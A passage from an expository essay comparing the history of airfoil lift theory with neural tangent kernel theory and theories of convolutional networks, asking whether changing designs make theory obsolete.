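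Report 460 filled these gaps with measurements. Between April 1931 and February 1932, the NACA team tested metal models with a 5-inch chord in a wind tunnel filled with compressed air. Air at 20 times normal pressure flows around a small model much as ordinary air flows around a large wing, so the results were more reliable than those from earlier tunnels. The team varied the thickness, the height of the mean line and the position of its highest point, one at a time. The sections' four-digit names record these choices. For example, the 2412 section is 12% as thick as its chord is long, and its mean line rises to 2% of the chord at four tenths of the way back.

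An engineer could look up a section's maximum lift and drag without understanding what caused them. For symmetric sections the report even offers a formula for the lowest drag coefficient, with thickness $t$ as a fraction of the chord:

$$C_{D,\min} = 0.0056 + 0.01\,t + 0.1\,t^2$$

This predicts 0.0082 for the NACA 0012, and the measured value was 0.0083. The constants come from fitting a curve to the tests rather than from the physics of air.

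The NACA team still used Prandtl's theory to convert wind tunnel measurements on short models into values for the section alone. But the team took the basic thickness pattern of the whole series from two successful older sections, the Göttingen 398 and the Clark Y. According to the aviation magazine Flying, Colonel Virginius Clark drew the Clark Y in 1922 by flattening most of the underside of a wartime Göttingen section.

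The catalogue also had to be kept up to date, and *Aerodynamic characteristics of a large number of airfoils* (Pinkerton and Greenberg, 1938) added many more sections to it. A shape outside the catalogue had to be tested in a wind tunnel, whereas Munk's integral could give its angle of zero lift by calculation. So the measurements were tied more closely to the designs of their day than the theory was.

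### The Davis wing

In 1937 David Davis, a lone inventor, offered a wing section he had designed to Consolidated Aircraft, a builder of flying boats in San Diego. Vincenti (1986) reconstructs the episode in *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design*. Davis had derived his shapes from equations with no valid basis in fluid physics. To test them, he mounted models above a board on the roof of a borrowed Packard and photographed pressure gauges while the car ran at high speed. After two years he realized that trying every version would take the rest of his life. By his own account, he then "sat in a chair for three days" and settled on plus one and minus one for the constants in his equations.

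That summer, engineers at the California Institute of Technology tested a model of the Davis wing against one with a standard NACA section. The Davis wing had about 10% less drag at the lift needed for long-range flight. The results were so good that Clark Millikan, who reported them, at first suspected an error. His staff measured both models again, polished the NACA model to the same finish and repeated the tests, but the difference remained. Millikan could not explain it and warned that the advantage might disappear at full size. In 1938 Consolidated chose the Davis section anyway for the B-24, which became the most-produced American bomber of the Second World War.

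The cause was probably a smooth boundary layer. Dreese's *Laminar Airfoils Made Easy* describes the Davis section as achieving laminar flow by accident, a few years before NACA designed sections for that purpose. By 1937 the circulation theory was more than thirty years old, and it still applied to the wings being built. It couldn't answer Consolidated's question because the question was about friction, which the theory had always left out, and not because wings were redesigned often.

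### British resistance to the circulation theory

A theory can also be available when it is needed and still be accepted by few experts. *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (Bloor, 2011) studies why British experts were slow to accept the circulation theory, although an English engineer, Frederick Lanchester, had been among the first to propose it. They had begun with Rayleigh's approach, which predicts only a quarter of the measured lift at 5 degrees. Even after they discovered its failings, they resisted the German circulation theory for more than a decade, according to Chicago Reference's account of the book.

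Bloor attributes the resistance to two traditions of mathematics. The leading British experts had trained at Cambridge, whose demanding mathematics examination rewarded rigorous work on basic equations. Their German counterparts came from technical schools, where, according to a column in *Flying*, practical interests were not considered uncouth.

The British reasonably objected that Kutta's condition at the rear edge was an observation added to the equations, and that by Kelvin's theorem a frictionless fluid could never acquire circulation, so the circulation must always have existed. Horace Lamb, author of the standard British textbook on fluids, gently made fun of this in a 1924 lecture (Bloor, quoted in Johnson 2012). The Göttingen engineers accepted this gap in the theory because the calculated lift was right.

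The delay in the United States had a simpler cause. Jones (1979), in *Classical Aerodynamic Theory*, recalls that the European work remained virtually unknown there throughout the First World War, until NACA began to translate it in the early 1920s. Wings changed a good deal in those years, from thin to thick, but that change caused neither delay. In deep learning too, a long interval between a working design and an accepted theory does not by itself show that the designs changed too quickly.

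### When the flow changed

The theory of lift assumes a fairly thin section, a small angle, friction confined to a thin layer, and air that keeps nearly the same density. The usual sections of 1903, 1918 and 1933 all met these conditions in ordinary flight. Prandtl calculated that air in front of a body moving at 80 metres per second is compressed by only about 3%, which he ignored. He warned that above the speed of sound "the phenomena are changed entirely".

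Pressure travels through air at the speed of sound. Ahead of a slow wing, the air therefore begins to move aside before the wing arrives. A wing that flies faster than sound outruns its own pressure signals, and the air changes speed and density abruptly at shock waves. Let $M$, the Mach number, be the speed of flight divided by the speed of sound. For a thin flat plate, the simplest theories give

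$$C_l = \frac{2\pi\alpha}{\sqrt{1-M^2}} \quad (M<1), \qquad C_l = \frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt{M^2-1}} \quad (M>1)$$

The first formula is the old one with a correction, which adds 15% to the lift at half the speed of sound. The second comes from a different solution of the flow. At 5 degrees and Mach 1.5, it gives a lift coefficient of 0.31 and a drag coefficient of 0.027, whereas the older theory gives 0.55 and zero. Near $M=1$, both formulas give a lift that rises towards infinity, which does not happen on a real wing, so that range needed another theory.

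Both formulas describe the same plate at different speeds. Between 1903 and 1933, by contrast, designers changed the shape of wings considerably, but the theory did not have to be replaced. So for the objection about neural networks, the number of new designs matters less than whether a new design breaks one of the theory's assumptions.

The break can also be partial. Between 1946 and 1948 Walter Vincenti, later the historian of the Davis wing, ran one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes a test of the new supersonic theory on two triangular wings at Mach 1.53. One wing was thickest 20% of the way back and the other 50%. The theory predicted that the first would have less drag, but in the tunnel the second did.

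The new theory ignored friction, as Kutta's had. Vincenti's team coated the wings with a glycerin mixture, which dries faster under turbulent air than under smooth air, and dusted them with talcum powder to see where they were still wet. The boundary layer was smooth over about a quarter of the first wing and three quarters of the second, which explained the unexpected result. Engineers already knew from slower flight that the layer tends to stay smooth where the pressure falls towards the rear, and the same rule fitted the supersonic wings. They had needed a new theory to calculate the pressure, but could still explain the friction with Prandtl's idea of 1904.

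## The neural tangent kernel since 2018

In 2018 three mathematicians found a calculation that turns a neural network's architecture into a function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For extremely wide networks, this function determines the whole course of training. Other theorists soon extended the calculation to most architectures in use, including transformers. But the NTK is a poor explanation of why deep learning works so well, because it describes networks whose internal representation of the data hardly changes as they learn.

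A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the value for a new input by combining the known values of the training examples, with weights that depend on these similarities. Mathematicians understand such methods far better than they understand neural networks, so if training a network amounts to kernel regression, much existing theory applies to it.

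### From steps in the parameters to changes in the outputs

Gradient descent is a rule for changing parameters, but users of a network care about its outputs. Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and targets $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

Let $g(x)$ be the list of slopes of the output $f(x)$ with respect to each parameter. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

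$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,g(x_i)$$

The output for any input $x$, inside or outside the training set, then changes by about $g(x)\cdot\Delta\theta$, which is each parameter's slope times its movement, added up. Putting the first formula into the second gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}K(x,x_i)\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its value for two inputs is large when changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction. A training step that corrects the output for one photograph of a horse therefore also shifts the outputs for other photographs if those outputs depend on the same parameters.

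This holds for a network of any size, as long as the step is small. But the slopes depend on the parameters, so $K$ changes a little after every step, and in general nobody can solve the equation for all of training.

### Why the kernel stops changing in a wide network

As Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), this difficulty disappears when the layers become infinitely wide. A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units is enough to show why:

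$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

Here $w_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$, $a_j$ is the weight out of it, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. All weights start as random numbers of ordinary size, and the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the output from growing with the width. Taking the slopes with respect to every $a_j$ and $w_j$ and multiplying them out gives the kernel:

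$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x') + a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big]$$

The first term comes from training the outgoing weights and the second from training the incoming ones. The kernel is an average over $n$ random units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value as $n$ grows, regardless of the random initial weights.

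The kernel also stays at that value during training, because each weight barely moves. The output's slope with respect to a single weight is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so gradient descent moves each weight by roughly that amount. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Ten thousand such changes add up to 1, which is enough to fit a target of ordinary size. Every term in the average has changed by only about one per cent, so the kernel is almost unchanged, and at infinite width it does not change at all.

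For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the kernel one layer at a time. The limiting kernel depends only on the number of layers, the nonlinear function and the spread of the initial weights. Their proof assumes a fully connected network, a smooth nonlinear function, infinitely small training steps, and layers whose widths go to infinity one after another.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out the consequence for the parameters. A very wide network behaves like its own tangent at the starting point $\theta_0$:

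$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + g_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The tangent model approximates a network near its initial parameters. It is linear in the parameters but can be a very complicated function of the input $x$. For squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the outputs of the network and its tangent model provably differ by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout training, where $n$ is the network's width. Theorists now call this kind of training lazy.

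### A case with two training examples

Suppose there are two training examples, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the remaining errors, target minus output, and let time be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For small steps the errors follow $dr/dt = -Kr$. The two errors influence each other, but their average and their difference shrink independently, at rates 1.5 and 0.5. These rates are the eigenvalues of $K$, the factors by which it stretches the directions corresponding to the average and the difference. At time 2 the average has shrunk to $e^{-3}$ of its initial size, about 5%, and the difference to $e^{-1}$, about 37%.

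If the targets are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0, the outputs at time 2 are 0.79 and 0.16. The second output started at its correct value, but training on the first example has pulled it up. The average of the two outputs is 0.475, close to the correct 0.5. The network learns this average faster than it learns that the two similar inputs have different targets.

With unlimited training both outputs reach their targets, and the formula for kernel regression gives the output for any other input:

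$$f(x) = \big(K(x,x_1),\,K(x,x_2)\big)\,K^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\ y_2\end{pmatrix}$$

This assumes that the network's output was zero before training. One can then calculate, without training a network, that a third input with kernel values of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two examples receives the output 0.67.

### What the kernel explained

Theorists had struggled to explain why gradient descent reaches a low training error on neural networks, whose loss surfaces have many local minima and saddle points. The kernel offers an explanation for wide networks. The squared loss is a convex function of the network's outputs, and with a fixed kernel, gradient descent moves the outputs toward its minimum. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is positive, the training error shrinks to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that this eigenvalue is positive when all inputs have length 1 and the activation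 function is not a polynomial.

Step-size rules like those from convex optimization, which seemed useless for deep networks, apply here. The theorem of Lee and colleagues holds for learning rates below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the two-example case, this threshold is 1.

The eigenvalues also determine which patterns a network learns first. Jacot and colleagues calculated them for 512 handwritten digits, using a network with layers 10,000 units wide. The largest was 0.0457, for a pattern that is nearly the same for every image. The next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. An error shared by all the images therefore fades about 42 times faster than an error in the next pattern. Patterns with small eigenvalues are often noisy, which gives a reason for the common practice of stopping training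 early.

The same numbers appear in guarantees about new data. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) quotes a bound by Cao and Gu for a network of $L$ layers trained on $N$ examples, which is proportional to

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{N}}$$

For the two examples above, $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ is 1.33 if the targets are 1 and 1, and 4 if they are 1 and −1. So the guarantee is better for the targets that the network learns quickly.

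More recent results give the error itself rather than only an upper bound. In *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues review a theorem for networks with one hidden layer. If such a network is wide enough, its output stays arbitrarily close to that of kernel regression for all inputs throughout training. Its error on new data then follows from the statistics of kernel regression. How fast that error falls with more data depends largely on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decline and how smooth the target function is, as measured by the kernel. Simon and colleagues add that the kernel reveals an architecture's inductive bias, because different architectures give the kernel different eigenvalues. The linear model also reproduces scaling laws (the regular decline of error with size and data) and double descent (in which the error on new data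 falls a second time as models grow).

### How well wide networks match the kernel

The first experiments were encouraging. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on points of a circle and compared the kernel before and after 200 steps. The kernel grew noticeably at a width of 500 but stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000. When they trained networks on just four points, the predicted spread of the final outputs was about right even at a width of 50.

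Lee and colleagues tested a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network and its linear approximation had similar training curves, and they suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might behave this way. But they had chosen small learning rates, and the mismatch grew with the size of the data set. They also warned that some layers of modern networks might be far from linear.

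These experiments compared a network with its own linear version under conditions that favour the theory, so they did not show that the best networks of the time worked this way. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues extended the kernel to convolutional networks and proved that a wide enough trained network predicts the same values as kernel regression. This allowed a more direct comparison, because researchers could now run the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network on real images. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) summarises a broad comparison from 2020, in which the kernels often did better than networks of finite width but usually did worse than conventional convolutional networks.

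*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared trained networks with regression using their kernels on training sets of increasing size. Two of the target functions were artificial. One is a sum of products of inputs, each product building on the one before, and the other depends on only a few directions in the input. For both, the network and the kernel had similar errors up to about 1,000 examples, but with more examples the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel improved at a similar rate until about 10,000 images.

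In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 artificial observations from the kernel itself, each with 15 inputs, and used two thirds for training. If a wide network is equivalent to its kernel, the two should predict the remaining third equally well. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over 50 trials.

| Method | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
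|---|---|---|
| Trained network, 10,000 units per layer | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with the NTK | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with the kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' error was about three times the kernel's. A second hidden layer lowered the network's error by 7% and left the kernel's unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice. But incomplete training could account for part of the gap. The theorem assumes unlimited training, and patterns with small eigenvalues take a very long time to learn at the study's learning rate of 0.002.

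The result for the second layer fits a more general weakness. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Bietti and Bach that a deeper kernel can represent no more functions than a shallow one when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In the limit of infinite depth, the usual kernel's predictions on new inputs no longer even depend on the input. St-Arnaud and colleagues avoid this collapse by letting the depth and the training time grow in step with the amount of data. But practitioners build deep networks because depth improves them, and this kernel does not explain why it does.

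### How much width the proofs require

Since the theory is exact only at infinite width, its relevance depends on how wide is wide enough. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, answers this for one version of the argument. He wrote out the complete proof in Lean, a system that accepts a proof only if a computer can check every step. His theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, and it guarantees with high probability that the training error shrinks exponentially:

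$$\|r(t)\|^2 \le \|y\|^2\,e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}$$

Here $r(t)$ is the list of errors at time $t$, and $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at infinite width. For 16 training examples with 8 inputs each, the theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units. Each unit has nine trainable weights, so the network would have more than 100,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3. For 32 examples with 16 inputs each, the theorem requires at least 10¹⁶ units.

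Most of this comes from one part of the argument. To guarantee that the kernel starts close to its limit, around 200 million units are enough for the 16 examples. To guarantee that it stays there throughout training, the width must grow roughly as

$$\frac{N^4}{\lambda_0^4}$$

When $\lambda_0$ is near 0.05, the denominator alone increases the required width by a factor of about 160,000. Doubling the number of examples would require sixteen times the width even if $\lambda_0$ stayed the same.

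The requirement is sufficient but may be far from necessary. The kernel described the networks of Jacot and colleagues fairly well at widths between 50 and 10,000. So networks can behave lazily at widths far below those at which anyone can prove that they must, and Zhu himself says his result has narrow practical reach. For networks of practical size, the evidence for the lazy picture comes from experiments, and their results are mixed.

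### Lazy training and feature learning

The most important criticism of the neural tangent kernel is that it describes networks that learn practically no new features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as an edge or a texture in an image. In lazy training, each hidden unit responds to a given input almost exactly as it did with the random initial weights. The network learns only how to combine a huge collection of random features.

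Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach raised this objection in December 2018, six months after the kernel appeared. They also showed that a network of any size, not only a very wide one, trains lazily if its output is multiplied by a large constant, because a tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the targets. When they pushed practical convolutional networks towards lazy training, performance got worse, as Liu and colleagues report. Lazy training therefore cannot explain those networks' success.

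Simon and colleagues repeat one of Chizat's experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a smaller network with three. With an output multiplier of 30, the loss falls but the larger network's weights hardly move. With the same architecture and task but a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses, so the larger network learns the structure of its target.

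That discovery reduces the number of training examples a network needs. If a target depends on only three directions out of a hundred, the kernel of a fully connected network still treats all the directions alike, so it needs enough examples to rule out the other ninety-seven. A network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights towards the three that matter. According to Simon and colleagues, who cite 2022 work by Nikhil Vyas and others, linear models often predict that a network needs far more examples than it does. The large gaps that Göring and colleagues measured are for targets of this kind.

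Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. If the factor in front of the output is $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, $n$ units can change the output by 1 only if each changes by about 1, so the weights and features must change substantially. Three groups studied such networks with one hidden layer in 2018, the year the kernel was introduced. Later work extended the idea to deep networks and led to maximal update parametrization (muP), a set of rules for scaling weights and learning rates with width. Theorists now distinguish a lazy regime from a feature-learning or rich regime, and the scale of the output largely determines which one a network enters.

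St-Arnaud and colleagues think this division is too simple. In a lazy network the response of each hidden unit changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, but there are $n$ units, and the combined length of all these changes is

$$\sqrt{n\times\tfrac{1}{n}} = 1$$

This change does not vanish as the network grows. They show experimentally that the last hidden layer as a whole moves away from its starting point, and they argue that theorists should not dismiss the kernel for lacking features. Their calculation is right, but it weakens the criticism only a little, because the full list of responses has length about $\sqrt{n}$ and a change of length 1 becomes relatively smaller as the network grows. The movement is enough to fit the training data but leaves the representation nearly as random as before.

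Feature learning also has limits as an explanation, because the amount by which features change is a poor guide to how useful they become. Göring and colleagues trained networks on real labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which contain nothing useful to learn. On CIFAR-10 the kernel changed by a similar amount in both cases. On one of the artificial targets it changed more with real labels, but this difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, while the error on new data stayed about the same. Theorists can describe what the lazy picture leaves out, but they do not yet have a general theory that predicts which features a network will learn and how much those features will help.

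### Why the theory lost ground

The neural tangent kernel theory described how a network's outputs change during gradient descent on a fixed set of examples. It assumed a fully connected architecture, very wide layers with a particular scaling of the weights, very small steps and, for the exact formulas, squared loss. If the objection about changing designs is right, the theory should have become obsolete when other architectures replaced the fully connected one.

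Theorists extended the neural tangent kernel to other architectures within about two years. By early 2019, Lee and colleagues could cite related work on convolutional, residual and recurrent networks. In 2020, Jiri Hron and colleagues covered attention, and Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs II* extended the kernel to nearly every standard architecture, including the transformer. The transformer was then three years old and is still the standard design for language models, so the theory caught up with it well within its lifetime.

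The absence of feature learning discredited the kernel as a general explanation, and this flaw applied as much to the networks of 2018 as to later ones. Before the kernel appeared, researchers had already published images of the edges, textures and object parts that convolutional networks learn to detect. The theory of lift similarly left out friction.

One change in practice, the growth of data sets, made the fault harder to overlook. The comparisons on artificial targets and images suggest that a kernel can perform about as well as its network on small data sets but falls behind on large ones. As data sets grew, the part of learning that the kernel could describe became less important. The fault had been there from the start, and a theory that included feature learning would not have had it.

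Simon and colleagues, who include Jacot, defend the lazy picture as a solvable special case. They compare lazy training to a material that bends slightly under a small force and keeps its internal structure, and feature learning to one that deforms permanently. Physicists learn a great deal from the harmonic oscillator, an idealised weight on a spring, although few real systems behave exactly like it. Theorists can likewise test new ideas on the lazy case because they know the answers, and a complete theory of deep learning would have to include it. The defence is reasonable as long as nobody presents the special case as an account of ordinary networks. The kernel also helped theorists define precisely what was missing, and they found the feature-learning limit for deep networks partly by asking which scaling of the weights would avoid the lazy limit.

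Some theorists try to keep the mathematics of kernels without assuming that the kernel is fixed. Li and colleagues propose a simplified model in which training can rotate and rescale the features. They offer it as a prototype for studying feature learning, and it does not yet provide guarantees for neural networks.

### Fine-tuning, data attribution and in-context learning

Researchers have found new uses for the kernel in language models, mostly where the network does not start from random weights. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller data set for a particular purpose. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and others (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning comes close to the linear regime. This is plausible because the pretrained model already has useful features, so a small change in the parameters may be enough for the new task. The slopes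 $g(x)$ then come from the pretrained model, and the kernel measures similarity in terms of what that model has learned. The kernel can therefore describe what fine-tuning does, but a theory of pretraining would be needed to explain the features themselves.

Data attribution is the task of finding which training examples are responsible for a particular output. The kernel is well suited to this because $K(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly a step on example $i$ changes the output for $x$. In the case with two examples, the regression formula gives the third input an output of 0.67 times the first target plus 0.27 times the second. Changing the second target from 0 to 1 would therefore raise the output from 0.67 to 0.93. For a large network, the alternative would be to retrain it on the changed data. TRAK, an attribution method for large models, uses the same approximation, treating a trained network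 as linear around its final parameters.

Both uses rely mainly on the formula for a single small step, which holds at any width. The formula does not assume a frozen kernel or a random starting point, so the objections to lazy training hardly affect it. It becomes unreliable only when the parameters move far enough to change the slopes.

Kernels have also helped to explain in-context learning, the ability of models such as GPT-3 to solve a new task from examples in the prompt without changing their parameters. Many researchers have looked for special circuits inside transformers to explain this ability. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) tested whether a fixed kernel could also learn in context.

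In one of their experiments, each prompt contained seven input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, and an eighth input whose output the model had to predict. All the training prompts came from the same 16 rules. Kernel regression took each prompt as a list of 47 numbers. With few training prompts, its predictions followed the average of the 16 rules, whatever the prompt. With more, it estimated the rule from the pairs in the prompt, which worked even for rules absent from training. With still more, its predictions began to follow one of the 16 known rules for every prompt, and its error on new rules rose again. The theory of kernel regression predicted these errors accurately up to 50,000 prompts, the most tested.

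The kernel learns simple patterns before complicated ones, as it does with the handwritten digits. Here the general method for new rules is roughly a simplified version of the memorised solution, so the kernel learns it first. Turnbull and Simon then trained transformers, which can learn features, and found that the theory also predicted how to delay their memorisation, by removing certain statistical irregularities from the set of training rules while keeping the number of rules the same.

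The experiment shows that in-context learning is possible without feature learning, at least for linear rules with a few inputs. Turnbull and Simon accept that a network with feature learning can do it more efficiently. Prompts in ordinary language are far more varied than lists of 47 numbers, and no one has shown that a fixed kernel could learn from them.

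## Theories of convolutional networks after the arrival of transformers

Theorists could recompute the neural tangent kernel whenever the architecture changed. Theories of convolutional networks were harder to adapt, because many of them explained the networks' success on images by features specific to convolution. In October 2020, researchers at Google published a transformer for images that lacked most of those features and still competed with the best convolutional networks. That result would refute any theory that made convolution necessary for good image recognition, so the objection about changing designs is stronger here than it was against the kernel.

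### Local filters and shared weights

A layer in a small image network might have 32 × 32 positions with 64 numbers, or channels, at each position, for a total of 65,536 numbers. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters that turns these 64 channels into 64 new ones has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. A fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes has 65,536 × 65,536 weights, or about 4.3 billion.

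Two restrictions, locality and weight sharing, produce this reduction. Locality means that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. With locality alone, each position would have its own filters, and the layer would have 1,024 × 36,864 weights, or about 37.7 million. Weight sharing applies the same filters at every position, which divides that number by 1,024.

Weight sharing also gives the layer a symmetry called translation equivariance: if the input image shifts to the left, the output shifts to the left by the same amount. (The edges of the image disturb this slightly.)

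A fully connected layer could compute anything a convolutional layer does, since training could set most of its weights to zero and repeat the others across positions. Convolution's advantage must therefore be that it represents useful functions more efficiently or makes them easier to find in training. Theorists had developed several versions of both ideas before 2020.

### Stability to small deformations

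Two photographs of the same face differ by small shifts and distortions, which a good classifier should ignore. In *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012), the mathematician Stéphane Mallat presented the scattering transform, a convolutional network that provably ignores them. Its filters are wavelets, short wave patterns of different sizes and orientations. The network filters the image, takes absolute values, filters again, and averages over a region. Mallat fixed all the filters in advance, so the network does no learning.

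Suppose a distortion moves each point $u$ of an image $x$ by a small amount $\tau(u)$, giving a new image $x_\tau$. Leaving out some smaller terms, Mallat proved that the output $S$ changes by at most

$$\|S(x_\tau)-S(x)\| \le C\,\|x\|\,\max_u|\nabla\tau(u)|$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\nabla\tau$ measures stretching and bending. Wavelets matter because of how they group frequencies. Stretching an image by 1% turns a fine pattern of 100 waves into one of about 99. A Fourier transform, which measures each frequency separately, registers a different pattern. A wavelet for fine detail covers a wide band of frequencies that includes both, so its response hardly changes.

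In 2013 Joan Bruna and Mallat reported that a simple classifier on top of the scattering transform had an error of 0.43% on handwritten digits, lower than that of the convolutional networks they compared it with. In 2015 Edouard Oyallon and Mallat reached 82.3% accuracy on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, but networks with learned filters were already above 90%.

Leonardo Petrini and colleagues tested in 2021 whether trained networks have the stability that Mallat described. They compared how strongly a network's output reacts to a smooth deformation and to random noise of the same size. Common architectures had no special stability before training, but the successful ones acquired it during training, and the more stable networks made fewer errors. Mallat was therefore right that good image classifiers have this stability, but convolution alone doesn't provide it.

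### Depth and compositional functions

In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015), Nadav Cohen, Or Sharir and Amnon Shashua asked why convolutional networks need many layers. They studied convolutional arithmetic circuits, networks that combine neighbouring positions by multiplying their values, because they could describe the whole of such a network with algebra.

Suppose an image is divided into $N$ patches, each described by $r$ numbers. The network's output is a weighted sum of products, each containing one number from every patch, and a huge table of coefficients gives the weights. A network with one hidden layer builds this table as a sum of simple pieces, one for each hidden unit. When the table is arranged as a matrix, with the odd-numbered patches along one side and the even-numbered ones along the other, each piece has rank 1, meaning it has only one independent row. A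 deep network first combines neighbouring patches in pairs, and each pair can multiply the rank by $r$. With $N/2$ pairs, the table's rank can reach $r^{N/2}$, so the shallow network needs at least that many hidden units to match it, or $10^{32}$ for 64 patches and $r=10$.

Cohen and his co-authors proved that, among networks that multiply neighbouring values, a shallow network must be exponentially large to match a deep one for almost every setting of the deep network's weights. But almost nobody trains such networks. In 2016, Cohen and Shashua analysed networks with the usual nonlinear functions and found that this held for only some deep networks, not almost all.

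Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues made a similar argument about the function to be learned. Suppose it has $n$ inputs and $m$ derivatives, a measure of smoothness. To approximate an arbitrary function of this kind with error $\epsilon$, a shallow network needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-n/m}$ units. Now suppose the function combines its inputs two at a time, then combines the results two at a time, and so on. A deep network with the same tree structure only has to approximate $n-1$ functions of two inputs each, which takes about

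$$(n-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/m}$$

units. With eight inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.1, the formulas give 100 million units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one, ignoring constants. In this theory the benefit comes from locality, and weight sharing is only a bonus.

Both arguments concern what a network can represent. They don't show that gradient descent will find the right weights, and nobody has shown that the function for recognising a cat has the required tree structure.

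### The number of training examples

Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora included training in their explanation in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020). They give a task for which a convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples, regardless of the input size $d$, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows as $d^2$.

In the simplest version, the inputs are random numbers and the label indicates whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second half. A convolutional network that squares each input with shared weights and adds up the squares in each half has only a few parameters to learn.

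The fully connected network faces a harder problem because its random initial weights favour no direction. Rotating all the inputs mixes their coordinates, but gradient descent then produces a correspondingly rotated network that makes the same predictions. The network therefore learns the original task no more easily than any rotated version of it. Describing a rotated version takes about $d^2$ numbers, which have to come from the training examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates, $d^2$ is about 9.4 million.

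In 2024, Aakash Lahoti and colleagues analyzed the effects of locality and weight sharing separately. They considered images of $k$ patches with $d$ numbers each, in which a signal can appear in any patch, and found that both restrictions reduce the number of training examples needed. Up to constants and logarithms, a convolutional network needs at most $k+d$ examples, a network with local but unshared filters needs at least $kd$, and a fully connected network needs at least $k^2d$. For 64 patches of 48 numbers, these expressions equal 112, about 3,000 and about 197,000.

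### The vision transformer and the convolutional reply

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch as a token. Attention can connect opposite corners of the image in the first layer. In Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, Maithra Raghu of Google said that convolutional networks, by contrast, "start off being very local and slowly get a global perspective".

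The new design needed more data. The table compares the ImageNet accuracies of the best vision transformer in that paper and a large residual network that Alexander Kolesnikov and colleagues, also at Google, had trained on similar data.

| Images used for pretraining | Vision transformer | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 81.3% |
| 14 million | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| 300 million | 88.6% | 87.5% |

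This pattern fits the theories about training examples. A built-in assumption helps when data are scarce, and a more flexible network can learn that assumption, or a better one, when data are plentiful. But the amount of data a vision transformer needs also depends on how it is trained. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained one on the 1.3 million ImageNet images alone and reached 81.8% accuracy, mainly by using stronger data augmentation, which means cropping, recolouring and mixing the training images.

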